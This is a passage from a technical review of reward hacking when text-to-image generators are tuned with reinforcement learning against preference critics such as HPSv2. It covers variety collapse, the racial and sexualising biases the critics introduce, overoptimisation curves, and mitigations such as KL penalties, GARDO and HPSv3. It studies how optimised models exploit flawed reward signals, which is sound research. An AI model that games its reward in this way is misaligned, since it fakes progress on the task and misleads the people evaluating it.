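| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the generator's range of styles by about three quarters and its range of tones by more than half. All of these measures except layout compare pictures made for different prompts, so the loss also means that the generator followed instructions less well. When a prompt asked for a black-and-white or dimly lit picture, the tuned generators tended to produce one with their usual look.

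Twenty people then compared sets of pictures from five generators and picked the set that best showed the requested variety without repetition. Equally good generators would each have received about 20% of the votes. For tone, untuned FLUX received 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, FLUX received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the study to show this failure, but the human votes agree with the automatic measures and the gaps are large.

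There are two explanations for the collapse. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes it to scoring pictures one at a time. Suppose a critic gives studio portraits 0.31 and candid ones 0.30. A generator that makes half of each averages 0.305, while one that makes only studio portraits averages 0.31, so maximising the score eliminates the candid ones. GRPO updates the generator as strongly for a gap this small as for a large one. On this account, even a critic with perfect taste would cause the same collapse, because scoring each picture on its own doesn't reward variety.

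Chen and colleagues instead blame biases in the critic, such as higher scores for glossy, smooth pictures. They learned a correction to HPSv2.1's text vector and trained FLUX on the corrected score. The tuned model's pictures were more varied than untuned FLUX's on all four measures, even though the corrected critic still scored one picture at a time.

This comparison is inconclusive because the corrected run may have preserved some variety simply through weaker optimisation. It lasted 20 steps, while the two GRPO runs lasted 300. Step counts are not directly comparable because the methods update the generator differently, but the corrected run also raised HPSv2.1 less, to 0.343 against 0.361 and 0.367. The same caveat applies to SRPO, which also trained for 20 steps and tries to offset the critic's biases by contrasting positive and negative prompt words. It beat untuned FLUX on three of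 the four measures but did not raise HPSv2.1. Both accounts are probably partly right, since the form of the score explains why a generator's output becomes less varied, and the critic's biases explain which kinds of images remain.

Adding CLIP similarity to the reward had mixed results. With Flow-GRPO, face similarity fell to 0.276, slightly better than in untuned FLUX, but the style measure recovered only to 0.133. With DanceGRPO, the range of styles shrank further.

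### Changes the prompt did not ask for

A reward model's preferences can extend to how the people in a picture look. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at Princeton and Harvard, examined what happens to perceived race, gender and sexual content when a program optimises pictures against common reward models.

ReNO uses the gradient of the critic's score to adjust the random noise that a generator turns into a picture. It repeats this for 100 rounds and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The process takes little compute because the three generators used each produce a picture in a single step. The baseline optimises a simple measure of fine detail that involves no training data. Any change that the baseline also produces comes from the optimisation or the generator, not from learned preferences.

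One experiment used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women doing ordinary things, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of flagged pictures the most, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of bare skin on each figure also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

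Another experiment used prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", which specify neither race nor gender. The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender, such as a Black woman. They then optimised the noise against each critic and classified the person again. After optimisation against HPS, 86.1% of the pictures of Black people were classified as White, compared with 80.5% for ImageReward. Pictures of White people were still classified as White in 99.1% of cases with HPS and 96.7% with ImageReward.

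On average across the Asian, Black and Latino starting groups, 89.2% of pictures changed to White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, compared with about 21% with PickScore and 20% with the detail baseline. PickScore shifted people towards White hardly more than the detail baseline, which uses no learned preferences, but it changed perceived race more often in other directions. With PickScore, 51.0% of the pictures that began as Asian stayed Asian, compared with 81.6% for the detail baseline, and 16.1% of those that began as White became Black, compared with 2.3%.

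The critics' scores for existing pictures show a similar bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested critics on sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the gap between scores for men and women tracked the share of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The effect was weaker in pictures with uniforms and workplace backgrounds, perhaps because these gave the critic other evidence of the occupation.

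The race classifier is a weak point in the design. It compares each picture's CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of people who had stated their own race, and HPS is also a version of CLIP. Optimising against HPS might therefore change the classifier's output more than it changes the race a person would perceive. The matched-picture test does not use this classifier and shows the same preference for White subjects, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, though the exact percentages are less certain. The audit also does not show how large the effect would be if the optimisation changed a generator's weights over many prompts, as reinforcement learning does.

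### The rise and fall of true quality

These studies all compare pictures before and after optimisation, or follow automatic scores during it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall of the gold reward for language models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons that the gold model labelled.

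They expressed the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the reward at the peak is β times d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the reward peaks at about 3.1 when d ≈ 10.3. It drops to about 2.0 by d = 20, and at d ≈ 28 the tuned model is no better than the original. Lowering β to 0.25 moves the peak to d ≈ 20.1 and raises the peak reward to about 5.0.

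A modest improvement in the critic can therefore allow much more optimisation. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, and larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, which implies a smaller β. More training comparisons also helped. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Choosing the best of n outputs gave a similar curve, R(d) = d · (α − βd). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results at 60,000. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

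*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the curve can take different shapes when the proxy is imperfect. If a critic scores every picture exactly 5 points too high, its ranking is still perfect, so selecting by it can never make the results worse. With other errors, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape depends on how the critic's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

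None of the image studies discussed here measures a comparable curve, with people or a gold model judging the pictures at successive points in a run. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) warns that excessive optimisation can degrade a generator, citing Gao and colleagues' language-model result and the early image work of Black and colleagues. Hong and colleagues plot scores at many steps, but all of those scores are automatic.

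*WTF?!* (2026), a paper on tuning flow models, comes closest to measuring how the effects of reward pressure change with its strength. It compares versions of a text-to-image model retrained with different weights on the reward. Raising the weight from 10 to 40 increased HPSv2 by 0.023 but reduced variety, lowering two measures of diversity by 0.022 and 0.013. The comparison does not identify a point where the pictures start to get worse.

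One before-and-after comparison is enough to show exploitation if the proxy rises a lot and an independent measure of the same quality does not. Deciding when to stop requires the full curve, and nobody in this literature can yet say where it peaks for HPSv2 or any other image critic.

### Why the damage is hard to detect

A rising reward does not show whether the pictures are improving or the generator is exploiting the critic. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) presents a method that reaches high PickScore and HPSv2 values, but its appendix states that a higher reward "does not necessarily equate to superior image quality" and that the optimised pictures often contain too much detail. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same excess detail, along with high-frequency noise, in generators trained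 through a reward model's gradient.

The obvious remedy is to check the result with a different score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, trained on Aesthetic Score, PickScore or HPSv2 and used ImageReward for evaluation. The results of Chen and colleagues show how far such checks can be trusted. These are scores for the generators whose variety collapsed:

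| Measure | FLUX.1-dev, untuned | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align (picture quality) | 4.922 | 4.930 | 4.969 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
| GenEval (objects, counts, colours, positions) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the generator's accuracy on simple instructions by over a fifth, as measured by GenEval, which checks the contents of each picture. Judged only by PickScore, ImageReward and Q-Align, the training appeared to do no harm and perhaps some good.

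PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from CLIP and are trained on choices between generated pictures, so they probably share many errors. ImageReward starts from a different network, BLIP, but it was trained on similar pictures and similar human judgements, so it may still have some of the same blind spots. Critics that share an architecture can also have different blind spots, since the original CLIP's score dropped clearly in a case where PickScore's did not. Scores can also disagree between studies. Training against HPS raised the score from the aesthetic predictor that Hong and colleagues used, but lowered the score from the one that Chen and colleagues used.

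Reward models can also give lower scores to better pictures. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones, then generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The pictures from detailed prompts were richer, and an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt rated them higher (6.780 against 6.555). Most scores that use the prompt fell: CLIP similarity from 0.340 to 0.326, ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, and HPS and PickScore by tiny amounts.

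Ba and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for CLIP's score. Let I(v;t) be the information that the picture v and the text t share, I(v|t) the information in the picture that goes beyond the text, and I(t) the information in the text. Then

score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · (I(v;t) + I(v|t)) )

Extra detail in the picture increases the denominator. Take a prompt with 4 units of information. A plain picture that shares 3 units with the prompt and has 3 units that are not in the prompt scores 3/√24 ≈ 0.61. A rich picture that shares 3.2 units and has 8 that are not in the prompt scores 3.2/√44.8 ≈ 0.48, although it matches the prompt slightly better. CLIP does not compute these quantities, so the formula is an analogy, but it gives a reason why a score based on similarity to a short text could penalise detail.

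A separate test in the same paper limits the claim. It compared a rich picture from a modern generator with the picture that a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred. PickScore scored the rich picture higher in 75.4% of pairs, HPSv2 in 71.6%, and CLIP in only 52.8%. Training on human choices had therefore corrected much of CLIP's bias, at least when the rival picture came from an older generator. It is also debatable whether a lower score for a rich picture is always a mistake, because a picture full of things the user did not request matches the request less closely.

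Ba and colleagues predict that current reward models will push strong generators towards sparse, plain pictures. This conflicts with the reports of excessive detail above, and with their own observation that training on PickScore added detail while distorting colour and style. Held-out scores again rose despite the damage, with ImageReward going from 0.955 to 1.106 and the aesthetic score from 6.555 to 6.924, while GenEval's colour accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Training on HPSv2 by the same method left overall GenEval accuracy unchanged at 0.69, so the damage depends on the critic and on how strongly the generator is optimised against it.

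### What a sound test needs

Human comparison has to come first, because the critic stands in for human preference. Raters should see pictures from the tuned generator and the base model side by side, for prompts not used in training, without knowing which is which. Comparing several tuned generators is not enough, since the winner may still be worse than the base model. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes such a test. After reward scores had risen on a set of held-out prompts, people compared pictures for the same prompts blind and judged whether the tuned generator's were better, the same or worse.

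Raters in such tests should also judge appeal, visual faults and the match to the prompt separately, since Hong and colleagues' results show that one can improve while another declines. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% takes about 2,400. Repeating the 400-comparison test at ten points in a training run would take 4,000 comparisons, less than 1% of the number in HPSv2's training set, so a first human-rated version of Gao and colleagues' curve for images is feasible.

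Automatic scores remain useful between human tests, provided that at least one differs from the reward in what it measures, its training data and its architecture. GenEval qualifies when the reward is a preference model, because it checks for specific objects and colours and does not measure aesthetic appeal. It stops being independent if developers use it to choose settings or to decide which version of the generator to keep, because they are then optimising for it too.

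Variety should be measured separately, because a rater who sees one pair of pictures at a time may prefer the tuned generator's glossy portrait every time without noticing that the face is always the same. The test should compare several pictures for one prompt, to reveal repetition, and pictures for many different prompts, to reveal a uniform style that overrides instructions. Both results should be compared with the base model's. The test should also include prompts that don't specify race or gender, and people or a classifier unrelated to the critic should record the apparent race and gender of those shown before and after tuning.

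## First view: freeze the critic and restrain the generator

The simplest response to over-optimisation is to freeze the critic and limit how far the generator can move from the base model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes preference reward models as accurate only within their training data distribution. The base model makes recognisable pictures, so a generator that stays close to it should stay where the critic's scores are accurate.

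Freezing the critic also has the practical advantages that training requires no new human choices and that a score at step 1,000 means the same as a score at step 10. The critic may be wrong about a picture, but its error on that picture won't grow during training.

The argument assumes that the base model's pictures resemble the critic's training pictures. Developers now use HPSv2 to tune much better generators than the ones whose pictures it was trained on. Staying close to a modern base model keeps the generator from making bizarre pictures, but its pictures may still be unlike those that HPSv2's annotators ranked.

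### What a KL penalty aims for

The usual restraint is a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model produces picture x, and p(x) the probability that the tuned generator does. The KL divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σₓ p(x) · log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

It is zero when the two generators behave identically and large when the tuned generator often makes pictures that the base model almost never makes. Training then maximises

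average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator under this objective has a simple form:

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Here r(x) is the critic's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p₀(x) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

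β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Training cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when p equals p*.

He and colleagues use this result to compare two pictures:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

If the critic gives both pictures the same score, the generator favors the one the base model was more likely to produce. If the critic wrongly scores the worse picture higher, a large β reduces the effect of the error but does not remove it.

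No program can sum over all possible pictures, so the penalty applies at each denoising step. Liu and colleagues give the formula for flow models. The tuned generator and the base model draw the next picture from Gaussians of the same width. The KL divergence is therefore the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance, which is proportional to the squared difference between their predicted velocities.

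### An example with three kinds of picture

Suppose a base model makes ordinary pictures 60% of the time, good ones 39% of the time and over-saturated ones 1% of the time. Their true values to people are 0, 1 and −2. The critic scores the first two correctly but gives over-saturated pictures a 3. The formula gives the best generator for each penalty strength:

| | Ordinary | Good | Over-saturated | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL from base |
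|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | −0.69 | 1.97 |

Tuning helps when the penalty is strong, and the true value is highest at β ≈ 1.8. At β = 1 the generator makes more good pictures than at any other setting in the table, but its true value is slightly below the base model's because 11% of its output is over-saturated. At β = 0.5 more than half is over-saturated, though the mean proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

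The best setting depends heavily on how often the base model makes the faulty pictures. If it made over-saturated ones only 0.01% of the time, and ordinary ones correspondingly more often, the true value at β = 0.5 would be 0.79 instead of −0.69. Supporters of restraint have this kind of case in mind, where the critic's worst errors are on pictures the base model hardly ever makes.

### Does the penalty prevent hacking or postpone it?

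Liu and colleagues claim that a KL penalty effectively prevents reward hacking. They adjusted its strength to keep the distance from the base model small and nearly constant during training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% at rendering text in pictures. Four automatic quality scores, measured on a separate set of prompts called DrawBench, did not fall noticeably. They say that a run with a suitable penalty can match the reward of a run without one while preserving picture quality, though it takes longer. When they used PickScore as the reward without the penalty, quality held up but variety collapsed.

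The quality scores are a weak point in this evidence because two of the four, DeQA and Aesthetic Score, did not reliably rank clean pictures above faulty ones in the test by Hong and colleagues.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, conclude instead that the KL penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. They agree that it slows the rise in reward, but they saw similar hacking with and without it when the runs reached comparable rewards. The passage on KL gives no scores or penalty strengths for these runs, so it is hard to judge how closely the rewards matched. In their experience, preference rewards lead to recurring styles, colours and templates, while rule-based rewards such as GenEval lead to missing or simplified backgrounds.

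Settling the dispute would require comparing picture quality at the same reward, but most experiments compare it after the same number of training steps. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 2,000 steps of training on GenEval produced an accuracy of 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with one. The penalised generator scored much higher on HPSv3, which was not used in training. This result fits both accounts, since the penalised generator had also learned less of the task. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* similarly reports that a penalty coefficient of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO learn text rendering much more slowly.

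The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement. A text-recognition program gives full marks to any picture with the right lettering, even if the background is ruined. Among pictures with equal scores, the KL-regularised optimum keeps the base model's relative probabilities, which favour normal backgrounds, so a generator can reach a high reward without hacking. With a preference reward model, the highest scores may go only to over-saturated pictures. If so, any generator that reaches those scores must make such pictures, however slowly it gets there. This would make Liu and colleagues' claim more plausible for checkable tasks and Liang and colleagues' more plausible for preference critics. However, it doesn't explain why Liang and colleagues found hacking to be worse with rule-based rewards.

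### Early stopping

Developers can also restrain a generator by ending the run before the pictures deteriorate. In theory this is closely related to a KL penalty. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, show that the best small update changes each picture's probability in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its advantage (here the reward minus the average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation). Repeating many such updates leads to

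p(x) = p₀(x) · exp( t · r(x) ) / Z

where t is the total amount of training. This is the KL-regularised optimum with t in place of 1/β. In this idealised setting, a short run without a penalty and a long run with a strong penalty produce the same generator.

Liu and colleagues report that the two are not equivalent in practice. Both statements can be true because a real network cannot adjust the probability of each picture separately. An update that improves the lettering on a shop sign also changes how the network draws the street behind it, and a penalty applied throughout training can counteract such side effects.

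Early stopping requires a signal that shows when to stop, and the reward is a poor one. In *When Anchors Shift the Target*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of their method on text rendering. Accuracy rose quickly for about 100 steps, but PickScore and ImageReward on other prompts fell from the start. Accuracy later collapsed to 0.34, long after the pictures had begun to get worse.

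The right moment to stop training also varies between methods and rewards. Cao and colleagues compared three rival methods, and for two of them they had to use versions of the generator from before a severe loss of quality. For RAM, one of those two, they used the version from step 150 when training on text rendering and from step 120 when training on PickScore, although other methods trained on PickScore for 400 steps. *GRPO-Guard* points out that stopping too early, on the other hand, leaves the generator short of what it could have learned.

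Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping as a safeguard. In their runs, adding HPS to a GenEval reward reduced and delayed reward hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate if training continued long enough.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A KL penalty on every picture also discourages improvements that the critic judges correctly. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, therefore penalizes only pictures whose scores look suspicious. For each picture, it calculates the share of the other pictures in the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the other two gets a difference of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest differences.

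GARDO also occasionally replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator, and it rewards variety. It uses a vision network called DINOv3 to turn each picture into a vector, then measures the distance to the most similar picture made for the same prompt. If the picture's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by this distance. This reduces the advantage of a good picture that nearly duplicates another, without rewarding bad pictures for being unusual.

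He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on text rendering or 2,000 steps on the objects in GenEval. None of the runs below divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy on the task | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (objects) | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
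| Text | KL penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text | GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Objects | KL penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Objects | GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Objects | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

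On text rendering, GARDO reached the same accuracy as the run without a penalty, but with an HPSv3 score of 9.75 instead of 8.32. Because the two runs are compared at matched reward, this suggests that a well-placed restraint can reduce hacking as well as delay it. On objects, GARDO again did far better than the run without a penalty, but its HPSv3 score was lower than the base model's. The run with the ordinary KL penalty had the best HPSv3 and PickScore results on both tasks but learned the least.

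An ordinary KL penalty can also limit the new abilities a generator learns. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO succeeded 9% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 28% with no penalty, while GARDO succeeded 38%.

There are three reasons for caution. The method can flag a picture only if Aesthetic Score and ImageReward rate it lower than the proxy does, so it misses any error that all three share. The variety measure compares the same kind of vectors that the bonus uses, so part of the gain may come from optimising that measure directly. Most importantly for preference critics, these runs used text recognition and object detection as rewards, so they do not show how well GARDO works with HPSv2 or PickScore, whose errors Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are more likely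 to share.

### Anchors that move

Replacing the base model with a recent copy lets the generator keep improving, but it weakens the restraint. Suppose each round of training reaches the KL-regularised optimum, which then becomes the anchor for the next round. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the generator is

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp( k · r(x) / β ) / Z

Two rounds at β = 2 therefore have the same effect as one at β = 1. In the three-picture example, the mean true value would be 0.43 after one round, 0.35 after two and −0.69 after four. GARDO penalises only some pictures and does not train each round to its optimum, so the formula does not describe it exactly. Between steps 600 and 1,400 of GARDO's text-rendering run, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and variety from 21.60 to 21.03. These changes are small and in the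 direction the formula predicts.

Cao and colleagues examine a different problem with moving anchors. They study methods that add noise to a finished picture and train the generator to predict the velocity u that belongs to that picture. These methods weight each picture's loss by its advantage a, which is positive for good pictures and negative for bad ones. A positive weight pulls the generator's prediction towards u, and the pull weakens as the prediction gets closer. A negative weight pushes the prediction away from u, and the push grows with distance, so training can become unstable.

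To keep training stable, such methods also pull the prediction towards the prediction of a recent copy, here called v. If the weight on this anchor is ω, then for a good picture the prediction settles at

(a · u + ω · v) / (a + ω)

With equal weights, the generator moves only halfway from the old prediction to the good picture. Cao and colleagues prove that if ω is a linear function of a, it cannot both stop the runaway and leave the targets of all good pictures in place. Their method, AGA, uses the anchor only for bad pictures, where it keeps the push constant.

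They accept that this kind of anchor does not limit drift over a long run, so they add a separate penalty on the distance from the frozen base model. They compute this penalty at the guidance scale people normally use to generate pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.92 on ImageReward at its usual guidance scale of 4.5 but −0.50 without guidance, so a penalty computed without guidance holds the generator near a much worse version of the base model.

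The results, all from automatic measures, are good on the trained tasks and mixed elsewhere. Training on text rendering raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.97, but on DrawBench prompts ImageReward fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and PickScore from 22.45 to 22.16. A version of AGA trained without guidance had a slightly higher ImageReward, 0.83, when tested at the same guidance scale. With PickScore as the reward, ImageReward rose to 1.38 while CLIP similarity fell from 0.287 to 0.279, so the pictures may again have become more attractive and less faithful to the prompt.

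### Restraining each update

Other methods change how strongly the generator responds to individual scores. GRPO's clipping is meant to limit this response, but *GRPO-Guard* found that a systematic bias in the probability ratios kept clipping from ever taking effect in Flow-GRPO for pictures with positive advantages. The method corrects the bias so that clipping works in both directions. Human evaluators compared its pictures with the uncorrected method's, using 100 pairs for each of two tasks, text rendering and GenEval, and clearly preferred the corrected method's image quality. This does not show whether the tuned pictures were better than the base model's.

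GRPO divides score differences by each group's standard deviation, so tiny differences can count as much as large ones. Sun and colleagues remove this division and raise the score differences to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, for example, a difference of 0.02 counts four times as much as one of 0.01. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval when tuned with their method, compared with 0.54 when tuned with DanceGRPO under identical rewards.

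This helps if small differences are mostly noise and large ones mostly real, but a steady bias can also produce large differences. In the three-picture example, the good picture scores 0.58 above the base model's average and the over-saturated one 2.58 above it. The push towards over-saturation is therefore about 4.4 times as strong as the push towards the good picture before squaring, and about 20 times as strong after. He and colleagues found that removing the division alone helped only a little. On text rendering, HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the base model's 9.70.

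Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, work on the gradient route. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture fool an image classifier. If a small change to the pixels greatly alters the critic's score, the score there is probably unreliable. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score with the lowest score within a small distance ρ of the picture, which it estimates with one step against the gradient:

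flattened score ≈ r( x − ρ · ∇r(x) / |∇r(x)| )

It also searches for small changes to the generator's weights that lower the score. The critic stays frozen, but training no longer pushes the generator toward narrow peaks in the critic's scores.

In a run that tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, the sharpness of the critic's scores had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are only suggestive, because quantities that both change steadily during training can correlate without one causing the other. The before-and-after results are stronger evidence. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp, an existing gradient method, lowered PickScore from the base model's 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT added, PickScore rose to 21.53 and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 24.93 to 32.02.

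The benefit was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the final PickScore was within 0.01 of the base model's on the same prompts. (The bracketed gains for that generator in the paper's table do not match the scores beside them.) Seventeen people compared pictures from the same methods with and without RSA-FT, and preferred the RSA-FT pictures in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim describe this study as too small to be conclusive, and it, too, lacks a comparison with the base model.

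Flattening should work best against fine patterns that raise the score without visibly improving the image. It probably does little about broad biases. If a critic gives higher scores to saturated colour, slightly altered versions of a saturated picture also score highly, so the lowest score nearby is still high.

### Errors that remain and a strength that is hard to set

A KL penalty measures how far the generator has moved from the base model, whether or not the move was an improvement. In the three-picture example, the optimum at β = 1 has a mean proxy reward of 0.89 and a true value of 0.35. A generator that made 11% ordinary pictures, 89% good ones and no over-saturated ones would have the same proxy reward and a true value of 0.89. The objective would rank it lower because its KL divergence would be 0.55 instead of 0.27. Since the proxy rewards are equal, changing β can't reverse that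 ranking, and only a critic that scored over-saturated pictures correctly could.

The proxy reward also doesn't help us choose β. At the KL-regularised optimum, the derivative of the mean proxy reward with respect to 1/β equals the variance of that reward, which is never negative. Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the mean proxy reward, whatever errors the critic makes. We can identify the best β in the example only because the example specifies the true values.

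A KL penalty weight β that works for one critic may not suit another. If GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as He and colleagues recommend, the penalty's relative strength depends on the scale of the critic's scores. HPSv2.1's scores are much more spread out than HPSv2's, so the same β restrains the generator much less with HPSv2.1. Keeping the KL divergence constant, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this problem but doesn't determine how much divergence is safe.

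A developer can choose the strength of the restraint by using a second automatic critic, which may miss the same flaws as the first, or by having people compare images generated at several strengths. A new critic or base model could require new comparisons.

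## Second view: build a critic that is harder to fool

A KL penalty limits how far a generator moves, but it cannot correct a critic that gives its highest scores to the wrong pictures. Reward hacking exploits particular errors in the critic, so a second approach is to remove those errors before training the generator and then freeze the improved critic.

A better critic could greatly improve the generator's output. In the earlier example with three kinds of picture, correcting the critic's score for over-saturated pictures would raise the mean true value at β = 0.5 from −0.69 to 0.83. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, true quality also rose higher with better reward models.

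A frozen critic also gives developers a fixed measure, which they can test against human choices before any generator trains on it. Skalse and colleagues proved that no useful critic is unhackable, so the practical question is how far a generator can be optimised against a better critic before it learns to exploit it.

### HPSv3: wider data and a larger network

*HPSv3* uses a different dataset, network and loss from HPSv2. Its dataset has 1.08 million pictures. The researchers started with HPSv2's collection and added pictures from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, about 58,000 high-quality photographs, and 332,000 pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, whose users had already picked their favourites. The photographs are better than the pictures most generators can make, and HPSv2's data lacked examples of that quality.

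Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, while a single annotator had ranked each of HPSv2's training groups. The researchers kept only pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes most close calls, which make up most of the comparisons between one generator's pictures during reinforcement learning.

The network is Qwen2-VL, a language model with 7 billion parameters that also takes pictures as input. It processes the prompt together with the picture, which is about twice as wide and twice as high in pixels as the input to HPSv2. A small added network turns the result into a score.

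The new loss allows for doubt about each score. HPSv2 assigns a picture a single number. HPSv3 assigns it a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and computes the probability that a person prefers the first picture by averaging over both distributions:

p = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), with r₁ drawn from N(μ₁, σ₁) and r₂ from N(μ₂, σ₂)

Suppose the means differ by 2. With no spread, p is 0.88. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 2, p falls to about 0.73. If the picture with the lower mean is then labeled as preferred, the loss is 1.3 instead of 2.1. The network can therefore respond to a surprising label by widening the spread instead of changing the means sharply.

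The researchers also trained versions with some of these changes left out:

| Network | Training data | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the original HPSv2) | HPSv2's | 65.3% |
| CLIP | HPSv3's | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | HPSv2's | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | HPSv3's | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters, ordinary loss | HPSv3's | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters, new loss | HPSv3's | 76.9% |

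The new data and the larger network together added about ten points, though neither helped much alone. The new loss added 0.6 points here and 2.2 on PickScore's test set.

HPSv3's ranking of eleven generators was also closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore. But these tests all use existing pictures, and HPSv2 did well on such tests too.

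### HPSv3 as a training reward

The HPSv3 researchers tested their critic under optimisation by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 steps on each of four rewards: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. They judged that all four improved the pictures. The generator trained on HPSv2 tended to add meaningless accessories, objects nobody had requested and decorative spots of light. The one trained on HPSv3 did this much less, and its colours and shadows looked more natural.

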